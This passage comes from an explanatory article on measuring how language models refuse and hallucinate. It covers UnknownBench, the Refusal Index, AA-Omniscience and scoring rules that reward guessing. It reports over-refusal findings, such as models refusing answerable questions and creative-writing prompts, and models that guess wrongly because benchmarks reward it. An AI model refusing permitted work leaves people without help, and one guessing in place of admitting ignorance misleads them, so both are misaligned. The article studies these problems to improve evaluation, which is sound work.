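The refusals were well chosen, avoiding about 3.6 wrong claims for every correct one lost. Writing less about the other 248 people avoided only 1.7 for every correct one lost. On the shared subjects, the share of claims that were supported rose from about 49% to 56%, so the model did become more accurate, but by much less than the headline score suggests.

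Frequent refusals don't have to reduce the total number of correct claims. The official Qwen 3 4B Instruct model refused to write 243 biographies and still made 6,100 correct claims. In the official OLMo 3 7B models, preference optimisation raised refusals from 9 to 200 and correct claims from 4,638 to 5,230.

An evaluator can also group subjects by how well known they are. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* does this by counting how often each name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The advantage of filtering with the model's internal probe over document checks was usually largest on the rarer subjects, so it didn't come only from famous ones.

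### How much information do shorter answers lose?

In the same paper, fine-tuning Mistral-7B on its own text with the internal filter cut its biographies from an average of 63.1 claims to 10.5. Multiplying these lengths by the share of claims that were supported gives a rough estimate of 19 correct and 44 wrong claims per biography before training, and 8 correct and 2.5 wrong after. If refusals count as zero claims, the fine-tuned model makes about 5.7 correct claims per request.

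The training removed most of the errors and more than half of the correct information. The result is much better for someone who would have copied the whole biography, but someone checking a single date may no longer find it.

### Do the refusals fall on the right questions?

UnknownBench tests whether models refuse questions that have no answer. It has three parts. FalseQA uses false premises, NEC uses invented concepts, and RefuNQ replaces nouns in real questions with things that don't exist. Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in each part.

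Precision is the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. The last column is calculated from precision and recall. Each cell lists the result for reference text first and Recall Rewrite second.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 83.1% / 74.0% | 56.6% / 64.1% | 12% / 23% |
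| NEC | 79.0% / 71.4% | 43.9% / 66.3% | 12% / 27% |
| RefuNQ | 67.7% / 62.6% | 50.7% / 79.1% | 24% / 47% |

Recall Rewrite refused more of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused about twice as many answerable ones. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were the best of the methods compared, at 68.7 to 69.9%. But a model that refused everything would get 66.7% on these tests, where half the questions are unanswerable. Plain accuracy, which also counts answering an answerable question as correct, fell from 72.6% to 70.8% on FalseQA and rose by 3 to 4 points on the other two tests.

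These tests don't measure over-refusal directly, because a small model may be right to refuse an answerable question that it can't answer correctly. Refusing questions about invented concepts is also a different skill from recognising a failure to recall a real fact.

The Refusal Index, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong when it has to answer. A value of 1 means the harder a question is for the model, the more likely the model is to refuse it. A value of 0 means refusals have no relation to difficulty.

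Measuring both probabilities directly would take many samples per question. Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from two passes.

1. Ask every question and allow refusals.
2. Ask the refused questions again and require an answer.
3. Count the questions in four groups: refused or answered, and right or wrong once the model has answered.
4. Assume that the tendencies to refuse and to err follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, and find the correlation $\rho$ that best fits the four counts.
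5. Convert it to a rank correlation with $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$.

In the 100-question example, the model refused 25 questions it would have got wrong and 15 it would have got right, which gives an index of about 0.54. A model that refused 40 questions at random would lose 24 right answers and avoid 16 wrong ones. It would have the same 40% refusal rate but an index of 0.

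Pan and colleagues used four prompts asking for different levels of caution to vary refusal rates on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For the five models in their main comparison, the standard deviation of the refusal rate averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index. Asking for more caution therefore made models refuse more often without making them much better at choosing what to refuse. The index was less stable for Gemma-3-12B, at 23%.

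Across the 16 models in the study, accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index, and model family was the best predictor. Claude and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy predicted, while Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. These were 2025 models, so the ranking may have changed.

A model that rarely refuses can score well on the index and still give many wrong answers. Ranking models by the index was also less consistent across test settings than ranking them by correct answers (0.47 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The index gave the most consistent rankings only after Pan and colleagues statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate. It is best reported alongside the number of right and wrong answers.

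### Testing transfer and general ability

A refusal habit may not carry over to other kinds of question, and Wen and colleagues describe conflicting evidence. The R-Tuning paper argued that the ability to refuse is independent of the task, but a later study found that refusal training generalised poorly across subjects and models.

To test transfer, an evaluator should hold out whole question types as well as individual questions, then record right answers, wrong answers and refusals for each type. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, training Mistral on biographies with the internal filter raised the share of supported claims in its plot summaries from 13.6% to 59.7%. Mistral still wrote about ten claims per summary and refused only 2.5% of requests, so it was giving more correct information. But training Llama-2 on medical explanations with the document filter lowered the share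 of supported claims in its plot summaries from 47.4% to 38.2%, and it refused 36% of the plot summary requests.

If users will supply documents, the test should include them. In Pan and colleagues' tests of five models, the Refusal Index averaged 0.48 on Wikipedia questions without a document, 0.32 on a test that included passages lacking the answer, and 0.24 on one that included passages that contradicted themselves.

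Refusal rates may also differ between groups of people or places. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which models refused less often when asked to predict elections in Africa and Asia, about which they may have had less information.

General ability needs a separate check before and after training, with refusals counted apart from failed attempts. Becker and colleagues used IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify. The model trained on reference text scored 57.5%, and the model trained with Recall Rewrite scored 54.3%. The Recall Rewrite model refused 30 prompts, mostly creative writing, and on the rest the two models were within 0.2 points of each other. Adding creative tasks with normal answers to the training data might therefore fix the problem. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the score fell from 83.6% to 81.3% without any refusals. Becker and colleagues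 found ordinary reasoning slips, which suggests chance variation between training runs.

### Where do leading models stand in late 2026?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that refusing is better than answering wrongly. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and refusals.

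When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth. A year later, the leaderboard for the original questions listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads that version's leaderboard with 67.

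The table uses the published scores and accuracies to calculate the other columns.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (leader in 2025) | Original | 36% | about 31% | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | about 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

On the original questions, Claude Fable 5.1 improved on the 2025 leader mostly by giving far more right answers. It also gave somewhat fewer wrong ones, but when it didn't give the right answer, it was less likely to refuse. The hallucination rate can rise even as wrong answers become rarer, because it covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and that group shrinks as the model learns more answers.

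A low hallucination rate is equally hard to interpret alone, because a model that knows little can achieve one by refusing nearly every question. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. On the original questions, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods,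 so a method that replaces guesses with refusals can appear to make a model worse.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

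Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and refused if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also reduced right ones, so it would lower a model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

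They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds $t$. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules because developers give less attention to specialised hallucination tests. They also point out that a net score, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, sets the threshold at 50% for every use, although some errors are much more harmful than others.

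Kalai and colleagues argue that refusals will still be necessary even with search tools and larger models, because some questions, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public, will remain unanswerable. They add that a guess will still score better than a refusal when models are graded on accuracy.

A harder problem is that models may not be able to follow the stated rule. The small open models in Moon's tests barely did. Scoring with stated penalties would expose this failure and give developers a reason to train models to follow the rule. But the experiments by Kalai and colleagues show only how scoring changes a remedy's ranking. They don't show whether new leaderboards would change how developers train models. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a better incentive could more easily correct how often a model refuses than improve which questions it refuses.
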